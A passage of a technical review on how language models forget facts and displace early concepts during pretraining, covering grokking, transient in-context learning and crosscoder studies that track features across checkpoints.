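Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled measurement so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, replacing a small part of its data with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The Allen Institute had already released a run whose data was otherwise the same, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the inserted text. After a single exposure, 68% of the peak effect remained 1,000–2,000 updates later, 39% after 4,000–6,000 and 19% after 12,000–16,000.

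Those figures provide a check on the 2024 line. The checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the first measurement after an exposure came about 500 updates later on average. If the 2024 line's value at 500 updates counts as the peak, the line predicts 72%, 41% and 15% at the middle of the three intervals. The agreement may be partly luck, since the models, batch sizes and learning rates differ, but it gives the extrapolation some support.

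Banaei and colleagues also found that a single test at the end of training can hide the forgetting completely. The step size shrank to zero over the stage, so early documents had a much larger effect on the model than late ones, but less of that effect lasted. For documents inserted before update 4,000, the effect peaked at 0.0843 (in log probability per token), and 21% of it remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217, and 82% remained. Both groups therefore ended at about 0.018, which would look like perfect memory in a test of the final model alone.

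Step size affects forgetting as well as learning. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains a model to produce the identifiers of web pages, plots forgetting against the sum of all step sizes since a training pair last appeared. Half of the pairs' effect was gone when the sum reached about 0.42, which would take 1,400 steps at a constant step size of 0.0003. This run did not use weight decay, which can also cause forgetting by steadily shrinking the weights, so the forgetting came from interference. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves for a simplified network that forgetting grows with the number of later steps and with the similarity between the activations that different examples produce.

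In *Hubble* (2025), memory for passages inserted 256 times peaked around the last insertion and then declined, so even heavy repetition doesn't make a model remember a passage permanently. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that models had memorised and found that models forgot addresses throughout training, but some became extractable again when later text shared fragments with them. Similarly, the small networks of the 1980s could quickly relearn what they seemed to have lost.

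### Tokens that get worse while the model gets better

A prediction may deteriorate on shuffled data for reasons other than gaps between exposures. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 124 million weights five times, each time with a different random start and a different shuffle of the same 5.1 billion tokens. They saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they recorded the surprisal (−log₂ *p*, the usual loss in bits) of the same one million tokens, each in its own context, from text outside the training data.

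They fitted a smoothed curve to each token's surprisal and defined *forgettability* as the total of all the rises along it. If a token's surprisal starts at 15 bits, falls to 4, climbs to 7 and ends at 2, its forgettability is 3 bits, even though the model's final prediction is its best. Of the 269 real tokens with very high forgettability and very low final surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that the model later reversed.

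Frequent tokens had lower forgettability, as expected from the argument about shuffled data, but frequency alone accounted for only about 8% of the variation. A token's probability given the four tokens before it accounted for another 15 percentage points. So seeing a token often in a particular context during training seems to protect that prediction more than the token's overall frequency does.

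Common sequences are also safer because of the order in which the models learn. Early in training, the models' predictions resembled plain word frequencies, then statistics for pairs of words, then statistics for progressively longer sequences. Common sequences fit these rough statistics well, so later refinements are unlikely to disturb them. A rough rule may briefly improve the prediction of an unusual continuation, which then worsens when the model adopts a better rule. Chang, Tu and Bergen looked at 122 tokens that were very improbable given the preceding four tokens but that the model appeared to learn very early. For 89% of these, surprisal was lowest within the first 1,000 steps, then rose and fluctuated by large amounts.

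The curves were also very similar across the five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were, and often had the same peaks and dips. Since each run saw the data in a different order, a long gap between exposures to a token can't explain rises that all five share. The way the models predict must have changed at about the same stage in each run. This resembles the account in the 2024 thread, where a better predictor replaces a rough one, though here the rough predictor is a table of word counts and the predictions that get worse are for individual words.

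### Why average loss misses forgotten names

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, asked why forgetting rarely shows in the metrics that developers watch. The standard metric is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, first on 13 billion tokens from one general text collection and then on 49 billion from another. Perplexity on the first collection kept improving during the second stage.

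A model's average loss can improve while the model loses rare knowledge. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on knowing a particular name, and the model's probability for that token drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss on that token rises by 2.3, which adds only 0.0023 to the average. If the loss on each of the other 999 tokens falls by 0.01, perplexity falls by about 0.8%.

Liao and colleagues therefore tested memory for entities (named things such as people and places). They chose entities that appeared more often in the first collection than in the second. In one test, the model received 32 tokens ending with the name and wrote 32 more, and the researchers counted how many matched the original text. In the other, the model received the 32 tokens before the name, and they checked whether the name appeared in its continuation. Both scores dropped markedly when the data changed and recovered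 slowly, while perplexity on the same passages partly recovered.

That experiment changes the data, so on its own it is weak evidence about shuffled training. In a separate test, they trained a model intensively on selected passages and then returned to data with exactly the same distribution as before. Memory for the passages still declined substantially. Mixing the two collections and replaying old samples during training helped only slightly. The model supplied the missing name in 0.53% of cases without replay and 0.55% with the best method, compared with 1.45% immediately after retraining on the test passages. Because the model was small and its scores were low, these results are better evidence that forgetting occurs than that replay reduces it.

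### When the mixture changes

Actual pretraining runs are less well shuffled than the argument assumes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a run with three stages. The first uses 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural text. The second, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens that combine the highest-quality part of that data with many maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions and examples of following instructions. The third teaches the model to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-weight version and 100 billion for the 32-billion-weight one, with midtraining data mixed in.

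The last two stages make up about 2.5% of the smaller model's training text. Ordinary web text outside the highest-quality selection becomes rarer in these stages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports dropping lower-tier web pages entirely in the final phase while increasing code, maths and instruction data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) surveys many other models with similar stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that maths made up about a fifth of the 50-billion-token version of OLMo 2's midtraining mix.

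The model gets no further training on a fact that appears only in the discarded pages. Olmo 3's final two stages last at least 150 billion tokens, longer than the 105-billion-token threshold in the earlier example. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, and models forget more slowly when the steps are smaller. Some developers also replay earlier material. For example, *ZGCM-1* (2026) keeps shorter texts in its final long-document stage so that the model can still handle ordinary lengths.

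The concepts of belief and intent are less exposed to these changes than a fact from one discarded page. A confused user's question or an instruction that leaves something unsaid may train them just as well as a story does. But a mixture with more maths and code and less everyday writing probably trains them less per batch. None of these documents reports how often text about mistaken beliefs occurs at each stage, so the size of the change is unknown.

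### From facts to concepts

One result from Banaei and colleagues allows a comparison between the effect of training on many similar documents and the effect of training on a particular one. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers. At the end of training, papers of the same kind that they had not inserted had gained 0.042 in log probability per token compared with the original run. Training on a particular paper once added only another 0.023. Thousands of papers had reinforced their shared features, but the model had seen each paper's own content only once. The shared features could be scientific concepts, but they could equally be vocabulary and formatting.

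The protection also varies between human concepts. Belief comes up everywhere, but a concept confined to an obscure branch of law may occur so rarely that the model forgets it as it would a fact. Even for belief, these studies measure only the probabilities that models give to tokens. Chang, Tu and Bergen point out that a model can reach the same surprisal at different times through different internal strategies. It could therefore keep writing "drawer" after it had stopped using the belief variable. Detecting that change requires following features inside the network from one checkpoint to the next. Shuffling the data would not prevent the change either, because training on stories restores the variable only while the model's predictions depend on it.

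## How a better predictor displaces an earlier concept

Displacement begins when a network's predictions stop depending on a concept, so training on the shuffled text no longer repairs it. Researchers have observed parts of this process in small networks.

### How the old concept loses its support

Take a model that adds up several internal signals to reach a prediction, and let *u* be the signal from the variable for where Mira thinks the keys are. If the loss is ½(target − prediction)², the gradient for the weight *w* that multiplies *u* is

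∂loss/∂w = −average of (remaining error × u).

Gradient descent raises *w* as long as the model's remaining errors rise and fall with *u*. The next-token loss gives a rule of the same form, where the remaining error for a token is 1 minus its predicted probability if it came next, and 0 minus that probability if it didn't.

The belief variable forms first because it is simple and removes a lot of error. Another part of the network more slowly learns to predict Mira better, perhaps from a detailed record of her habits. As that part improves, the remaining errors no longer correlate with *u*, and the gradient stops maintaining the old weight, *w*. The weights that compute *u* affect the loss only through *w*, so their gradient shrinks as *w* does. Anything that erodes weights can then gradually remove the concept.

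How small does the old weight get? Suppose the old and new concepts each give an estimate of the same quantity. Both are right on average, their errors are independent, and the error variance is 1 for the old estimate and 0.25 for the new one. If the model puts a share *w* on the old estimate and 1 − *w* on the new one, the variance of its error is

w² + 0.25(1 − w)².

The error variance of the combined estimate is lowest when the weight on the old estimate, *w*, is 0.2, where the variance equals 0.2. Using the new estimate alone would give 0.25, so the model does better by keeping some of the old one. When the new estimate has an error variance of *s*, the best weight on the old estimate is s/(1 + s).

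| Error variance of the new estimate | Best weight on the old estimate | Extra error variance from dropping the old estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.0091 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000099 |

The weight on the old estimate reaches zero only when the new estimate's error does, so a better predictor doesn't by itself eliminate a worse one. But the benefit of keeping the old estimate falls much faster than its weight. Between the last two rows, the weight falls by a factor of about 9 and the benefit by a factor of about 90. Even a weak pressure against keeping the old concept can therefore outweigh its benefit long before the new concept is perfect.

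The assumption of independent errors favors keeping the old concept. If the new estimate already contains all the information in the old one, the best weight on the old estimate is zero, even while the new estimate is still imperfect. The belief variable is then redundant if the new estimate's information comes from elsewhere in the text. But if the network computes the new estimate from the belief variable, it still needs the variable as much as before, and only the direct link from belief to output has become useless.

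### How fast an unsupported weight disappears

One source of erosion is weight decay, a routine part of training. At each step, in the usual "decoupled" form, the program multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, separately from the gradient step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a weight with no gradient follows

w(t) = w(0) × (1 − 0.00003)ᵗ.

The weight halves about every 23,100 steps, and after 143,000 steps it keeps about 1.4% of its original value. Real training schedules lower the step size η during the run, which also slows the decay. If η fell linearly to zero over those 143,000 steps, the weight would keep about 12%.

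Weakening compounds across layers, so halving every weight in a simple three-layer circuit cuts the output to an eighth. But shrinking a signal doesn't change its direction, so a probe with large coefficients might still read a concept at 1% of its former strength. The concept becomes unreadable once other signals that use the same weights obscure it.

Decay also outweighs the gradient only when the gradient does very little to maintain the weight. AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way can still produce a large step. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, decay is stronger only if the average gradient is below about 0.2% of its typical size. A concept that still helps prediction slightly but reliably may therefore survive for a long time.

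### Memorised sums

The clearest observed case of removal comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

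The team found that the final network turns the two numbers being added, *a* and *b*, into angles at five frequencies and combines the angles with the trigonometric formulas for sums. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score built from cos(f(a + b − c)), where *f* is the frequency. The cosines all peak at the right answer. Memorised sums have no such regular structure, so the researchers could track the two methods separately. To measure how much the network relied on memory, they deleted the five frequencies from its outputs and tested how well it still did on its training sums.

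For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the deletion hurt its performance more and more, so the rotation method was taking over, although the data were unchanged and the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the network lost what was left of the memorised solution. The total size of its weights dropped sharply, and the test loss fell only then.

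The network grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which is a pressure towards simpler solutions. The decay here was also unusually strong. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, an unsupported weight halves every 693 steps. Each pass was one step, so about 1% of the weight would remain after the 4,600 passes of clean-up. The same shrinkage would take about 153,000 steps at the settings in the earlier example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, still treats grokking as the setting where this kind of tracking has worked most completely.

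The memorised solution disappears even though it gets every training sum right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by comparing how large each method's weights must be to give equally confident answers. A lookup table needs larger weights for every extra sum it stores, while the general method can handle another sum without any change. Above some critical amount of data, the general method therefore needs smaller weights than the lookup table, and weight decay shifts strength from the lookup table to the general method.

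If efficiency determines which method a network uses, the process should also run in reverse. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the general method and continued training them on small subsets of the same sums. Below a critical subset size, test accuracy fell from very high to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on that size. They call this ungrokking and describe it as a special case of catastrophic forgetting. The networks saw no new material, yet a method that worked only on the remaining sums replaced one that worked on all of them. This isn't a pure case of displacement, because the training data also shrank.

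The less efficient method need not vanish completely. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, running a circuit (a part of the network that carries out one computation) at strength *w* requires weights of total size w^(1/κ)P, where *P* is their size at full strength and κ is roughly the number of layers. Weight decay penalises the square of this size. With κ = 1, the penalty grows as w², which is almost flat near zero, so the best solution keeps a little of the less efficient circuit. With κ = 3, it grows as w^(2/3), which is steepest near zero, so the best solution drops that circuit. They also found some mixtures in real networks. Of 200 training runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, close to the critical size, at least 6 settled at middling test accuracy.

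Varma and colleagues say that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They also expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, so they don't expect a single sharp switch. The direction of the change matters for the claim about human concepts, because the network discarded a list of particular cases and kept a rule that covers them all. A belief variable is more like the rule, since the same variable applies to any number of stories.

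### An ability that appears and then fades

In other experiments, the model loses the general ability instead. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this ability can disappear during training while the training loss keeps falling.

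Their 12-layer transformers saw eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so a model could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could instead memorise the label for each of the 1,600 characters. To see which strategy a model used, the researchers replaced the labels with randomly assigned 0s and 1s, which made memorised labels useless.

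Accuracy on this test rose early and later sank. An earlier study with the same set-up recorded only the rise because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Making the models deeper didn't consistently help, but making them wider slowed the decline, which suggests that the two strategies were competing for room in the activations. Using more characters, or making some moderately more common than others, also slowed it. Language has both properties, and Singh and colleagues suggest this is one reason nobody had reported the effect in large language models, though they did not test such models.

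Regularisation had the opposite effect from the one in grokking. With a moderate penalty on large weights, in-context learning didn't fade for as long as the researchers trained, and memorisation tended to fade instead. Applying weight decay only to the layers thought to store memorised facts also helped to preserve in-context learning. So weight decay selects against whatever needs larger weights, regardless of what the network learned first. If the more accurate replacement for a human-like concept is complicated enough to need larger weights, weight decay would tend to protect the human-like concept.

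### Shared parts survive

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that shows what happens inside the network during the change. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on a similar task, with two labelled pictures in each prompt and 12,800 characters in all. The models eventually settled on a hybrid strategy. They needed the right label to be somewhere in the prompt, but they picked it out using associations stored in their weights and ignored which picture it was next to.

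The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to find out which strategy determined the output. Copying then gives the swapped label every time, while the hybrid strategy gives the label from training. The models went from nearly always copying to never copying, with a long period in between when both strategies were present.

The switch from the copying strategy to the hybrid strategy mostly changed the first layer. In the copying strategy, the first layer attaches information about each picture to the label that follows it, and the second layer finds the label whose picture matches the query and passes it to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer no longer attends to the preceding picture, but the second layer is almost unchanged and still finds a label and passes it on. The researchers checked this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints.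 Except at the very beginning of training, the models behaved as they had originally. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the model's strategy stopped changing.

If a better predictor takes an earlier concept as an input, any damage to the concept raises the loss, and training repairs it. If the predictor replaces the concept's function with a different computation that uses the same weights, the concept may be lost. Which case applies to the concepts of belief and intent depends on how an accurate predictor of people would work.

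Singh and colleagues' 2025 paper also offers a small mathematical model in which both things happen at once:

L = (E_old + μ) × E_new + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

E_old and E_new are the errors of the copying and hybrid strategies. The list of numbers *a* belongs only to the copying strategy, *d* only to the hybrid, and two further lists, *b* and *c*, to both. The constant μ means that the copying strategy can never bring the loss all the way to zero by itself, and α sets how strongly *a* and *d* compete. The gradient for *a* is

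E_new × ∂E_old/∂a + 2α‖d‖²a.

As the hybrid strategy improves, E_new approaches zero and the first term, which supports the copying strategy, disappears. The second term remains and shrinks *a* as weight decay would, with a stronger effect the larger *d* is. The shared parts *b* and *c* stay, because E_new depends on them. Without competition (α = 0), *a* would stop changing instead of shrinking.

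Setting μ to zero makes the old strategy as good as the new one in the long run, so the network permanently keeps whichever it learns faster. The team tried to create this condition in real networks by making the matching picture in the prompt identical to the query, which makes copying easier. In-context learning then lasted in the small models and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer ones. An early concept needs no special protection if nothing available to the network predicts better.

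Sharing a component between strategies may protect it only for a time. In another test, the team trained a network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then tried to build the copying strategy on top of its second layer. This worked with second layers saved after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences but failed with later ones, probably because the layer had become too specialised. A component can therefore stay in use while becoming less useful for other things.

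Another possibility is that the later solution extends the earlier one rather than replacing it. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the early, general solution is approximately a truncated version of the later, memorised one, like the first few terms of a long series. In this account, training moves towards the memorised solution throughout, and the model generalises along the way because it hasn't yet learned the finer terms. If this is right, the early concept survives as the coarse part of the later solution, but the model still loses the behaviour that depended on not having the finer terms.

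Evidence from language models is thinner. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a controlled task to track in-context learning in models of up to 8 billion weights, and finds that the cue in the prompt that controls the model's output changes during training. It describes abilities that develop at different times, but does not report that in-context learning as a whole disappears.

### Do networks keep the simple function they learn first?

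Image classifiers offer evidence on the other side. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on two-way choices, such as whether a photograph shows an animal or an object. They compared each network with a linear classifier, which just adds up the pixel values with fixed weights. If *F* is the network's answer, *L* the linear classifier's and *Y* the truth, the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for is

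I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

I(F; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing *F* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The second term is how much *F* reduces that uncertainty once *L* is known. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for most of the network's success. On one task, dividing ten kinds of picture into two groups of five, it explained 80% of the network's success at the end of this phase, compared with 31% for an artificial classifier that was just as accurate but made its errors at random. Later the network far outperformed the linear classifier, but the part of its success that the linear classifier explained levelled off and did not shrink, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example.

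Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't forget the simple function. But their measure depends only on the network's answers. If a network always answers correctly, then F = Y and the formula gives I(L; Y), the highest possible value, regardless of how the network computes its answers. So a network that had completely replaced the linear rule with something better would also appear to have kept it. The result does rule out a network that becomes more accurate overall while getting wrong many of the cases that the linear rule got right.

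They also prove a result about the weights. In a simplified problem, one input matches the right answer in all but a fraction *p* of cases, and the many other inputs are noise that happens to identify individual training examples. Training starts from the simple rule, with a weight of 1 on the useful input, and uses the noise to fit the exceptions. By their formula, the useful input's weight ends near 1 − 2*p*, or 0.8 if one case in ten is an exception. The simple rule survives because each noisy input is relevant to only one example. However, the problem has no weight decay, and it includes no better predictor, since the noise is useless for new examples.

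A sharper test needs inputs on which the simple rule and its successor give different answers. For each category of picture, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) generates artificial images that match the category's averages and covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together) but are otherwise as random as possible. Networks classify these images well early in training, when they rely mostly on averages and covariances, which agrees with *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022). As training continues and the networks come to rely on more complicated patterns, their loss on the artificial images rises again, even though the images still contain the simple statistics that were once enough to classify them.

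This failure is closer to what dxu feared, because it appears outside the cases that training covers while ordinary performance keeps improving. Language models' loss on the odd data at first fell and rose in the same way. Later in training it fell again, to below its earlier minimum, because the models used in-context learning to adapt to the data. A model that has stopped applying a simple rule by default can therefore compensate by adapting within the prompt.

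### What pretraining discards

All of these networks are small or narrow. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, ask a broader question about large language models, namely what kinds of information pretraining throws away. They treat a model as a lossy compressor, like the JPEG format for photographs. If *X* is the text going in, *Z* the model's internal activity and *Y* the text that follows, the best compression minimises

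I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z).

The first term measures the information the model keeps about its input, the second measures the information useful for prediction, and β sets the relative importance of the second. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, both quantities grew early in pretraining. Once the loss began to level off, the model slowly lost information about the input and moved towards the best possible ratio. The 32-billion-weight version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-weight version showed the same early growth but then failed to compress much further. Conklin and colleagues point out that studies of when individual features emerge in pretraining have found a matching pattern.

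The models mostly lose detail about exactly which token they have just read, beyond what helps to predict the rest. Across 47 models, those that scored better on benchmarks had a smaller share of their internal information about single tokens and a larger share about runs of two to four. The ratio of useful to total information also correlated with the scores (r = 0.52). Later training can change which information is useful. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, says that training on human preferences pushes out information relevant only to continuing raw text. The paper's own measurements show a milder effect, in which such training can add information about preferences while barely changing the total.

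The measurements showing a tendency to drop surface detail and keep context cover at most four tokens, whereas Mira's mistake depends on several sentences, so they don't establish whether this tendency favours concepts like belief. Mutual information also can't distinguish a concept the model has worked out from one that someone could work out from its activity, which was the difficulty with powerful probes and the quantum-field model. For the same reason, compression in this sense creates no pressure to drop a redundant concept. If Mira's belief follows from other things the model already represents, I(X; Z) is the same whether or not the model also represents the belief separately. The separate variable still occupies weights, however, and those remain subject to decay and interference.

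## Following individual features through training

To learn what happened to a particular concept during training, researchers have to locate its feature (its direction in the activations) and recognise the same feature in later checkpoints, because measures of total information can't track individual concepts. Locating a feature is hard because language models represent many more features than their activation vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and researchers have no list of features to start from.

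The usual tool for finding features in a single checkpoint is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. If a separate autoencoder is trained on each checkpoint, the features are hard to match because their order in each dictionary is arbitrary. Even two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random initializations learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together.

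### How a crosscoder works

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, took the crosscoder, originally a tool for comparing a model's layers, and used it to compare checkpoints. They pass the same text through every checkpoint and record the activation vector h(c) that each checkpoint *c* produces at the same layer and token. An encoder combines these vectors into one list of feature strengths,

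f = σ(Σ_c E(c) h(c) + b),

where each checkpoint has its own matrix E(c), and σ sets weak values to zero so that only a few features are active on any token. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which gives feature *i* a vector d_i(c). Adding up the active features rebuilds that checkpoint's activations:

ĥ(c) = Σ_i f_i d_i(c) + b(c).

In its simplest form, the crosscoder's training minimises

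Σ_c ‖h(c) − ĥ(c)‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i(c)‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to how much each active feature contributes. Ge and colleagues use a version of the penalty that levels off for large contributions.

Feature *i* is the same feature at every checkpoint because all the checkpoints share its strength f_i, so it always responds to the same text. Its vector d_i(c) can change between checkpoints. Suppose a feature represents where Mira thinks the keys are, and the first checkpoint has no such concept. A nonzero vector at that checkpoint would add to both terms of the loss, so minimizing the loss shrinks it towards zero. A feature therefore emerges when its vector grows from almost nothing, persists while the vector stays long, and disappears when the vector shrinks again. If the vector keeps its length but changes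 direction, the feature has rotated.

Ge and colleagues trained a probe for each feature at each checkpoint to check that vector length is a fair measure of strength. Probes did worse on features with shorter vectors, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and probe error.

A length of zero doesn't prove that a concept is gone. If a single feature's true contribution at some checkpoint is a vector of length *s*, and the crosscoder records a length of *n*, the feature's part of the loss is (s − n)² + λn. This is lowest at n = s − λ/2, or at zero if *s* is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder records a contribution of 1 as 0.8 and a contribution of 0.15 as 0. A concept that has faded because the model came to rely on a better predictor could therefore disappear from the dictionary while a probe could still detect it.

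### Most features last once they have formed

Ge and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints for each size. They used 32 checkpoints each from the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models, from random initialization to the final step, 143,000. Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

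A feature counted as present at a checkpoint if its vector was longer than 0.3. Most of the features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, which can be present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) because the other 11 come earlier. Ge and colleagues don't give exact shares for features that persist, rotate or vanish, but this result makes it unlikely that features vanished on a large scale after step 1,000.

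Rotation was much more common. Most features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. They then turned slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000. The sharp turn may be partly an artefact, because the measurement includes features that barely exist before step 1,000, and their early directions could be mostly noise.

Features that respond to more complex patterns tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.31 across 100 features, with complexity rated by another language model). If belief counts as complex, the feature for it would probably form late, contrary to the first step of the claim from the 2024 thread.

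These results come closest to displacement in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers". Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that mark the phrase "near the desk" or recognise where it ends formed later, and three of these were each the largest contributor to the right answer at different points in training. One of the three recognised the end of the phrase more accurately than another. So the parts of a computation can replace one another while the model keeps doing the same task.

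### When a feature matters to the answer

The length of a feature's vector shows how strongly a checkpoint encodes the feature, but not whether the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured use directly, in three models with about a billion weights each. They fitted crosscoders to three checkpoints at a time, which they identify by the number of training tokens:

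| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The test was again agreement between subject and verb. After "The octopi", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score is

m = ln p(wrong word) − ln p(right word),

and a feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much *m* rises when the researchers set the feature to zero. In an invented case, a model gives "have" a probability of 0.30 and "has" 0.10, so *m* is −1.10. Without the feature the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.15, *m* is −0.51, and the indirect effect is 0.59. The relative indirect effect then gives each checkpoint its share of the total:

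RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|).

Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, then checked the estimates for the most important features by removing those features one at a time. The shares agreed closely with the results of removal (average rank correlation 0.95). Shares based on vector length generally agreed less well (0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo).

Some of the Pythia features show the change from particular tokens to grammatical classes:

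| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so its first two checkpoints fall near steps 500 and 1,900, on either side of the turn at step 1,000. Much of the move away from token detectors is therefore part of a general reorganisation very early in training. But features kept changing after that, even though accuracy on the agreement tests had levelled off above 90%.

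Comparing only two checkpoints can be misleading. The feature for "man" mattered almost as much at the end as at the start, but anyone who compared only the first two checkpoints would conclude that the model had stopped using it. A feature may also have a small effect because another feature does the same job, so removing just one changes little. And because the researchers set average effects below 0.1 to zero, a feature with a share of zero may still have a weak effect.

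In BLOOM, early features often worked for only one language. At 6 billion tokens, for example, the model had a separate feature for the main verb in English sentences. Later features were more often shared by several languages. One feature responded to words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, and its effect was spread fairly evenly over the three checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that it ranked so highly because the word is prominent in their test sentences.

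The trend here is the opposite of the one in the 2024 thread. Token detectors lost influence, as did features the researchers could not interpret, while features with a recognisable grammatical role gained it. The researchers described each feature themselves after looking at the text that activated it most. They warn that it is easy to read human-like concepts into features, and note that a model may use concepts that ordinary language cannot describe.

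### A decay that depends on the dictionary

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied the same idea to weights instead of activations. A language model ends with an output matrix, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The score for token *v* is the dot product h·w_v, where *h* is the final activation vector and w_v is that token's row. The model then turns these scores into probabilities. They fitted one dictionary to all the rows at 32 checkpoints, so each feature stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a direction.

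They then sorted the features by how their strength changed. A feature counts as early-decaying if it is strong within roughly the first 60 steps, peaks by about step 200, and later stays below its early strength by at least 30% of its maximum, even if it never vanishes. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia, 24.1% of features decayed early, 64.4% persisted and 11.4% emerged late.

He and colleagues fitted a second dictionary to the same model, using 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards. Only 0.02% of its features were early-decaying. When they removed the part of the first dictionary's curves before step 256 and applied the same rules to the rest, 25.4% of its features still counted as early-decaying, so the second dictionary's later start does not explain the difference.

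So the two dictionaries describe the same later weights differently, probably because the first also had to reconstruct the nearly random rows from the start of training and gave features to patterns found mostly in those rows, which must weaken as the patterns fade. The second dictionary didn't need these features and could describe whatever remained of the patterns with others. Features weaken in both dictionaries, but only the first has a large group that decay. In the second, 91% of features were strongest at the first checkpoint but never fell below half that strength.

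Whether a feature seems to disappear depends partly on the dictionary, so a claim that it did needs to hold up when the dictionary is refitted with different checkpoints. Some findings do. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for the Pythia models, the output matrix reorganised most intensely between steps 512 and 1,600. The features that Ge and colleagues saw decaying from the random start haven't had the same check. Their crosscoders included the untrained network, and when they repeated the analysis with half as many checkpoints, they used every other one, which kept the early period.

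The features that do decay are also unlikely to be lost human concepts. He et al. suggest that these features may reflect the stage when the model predicts mainly from how common each word is.

### Subject number is encoded before it is expressed

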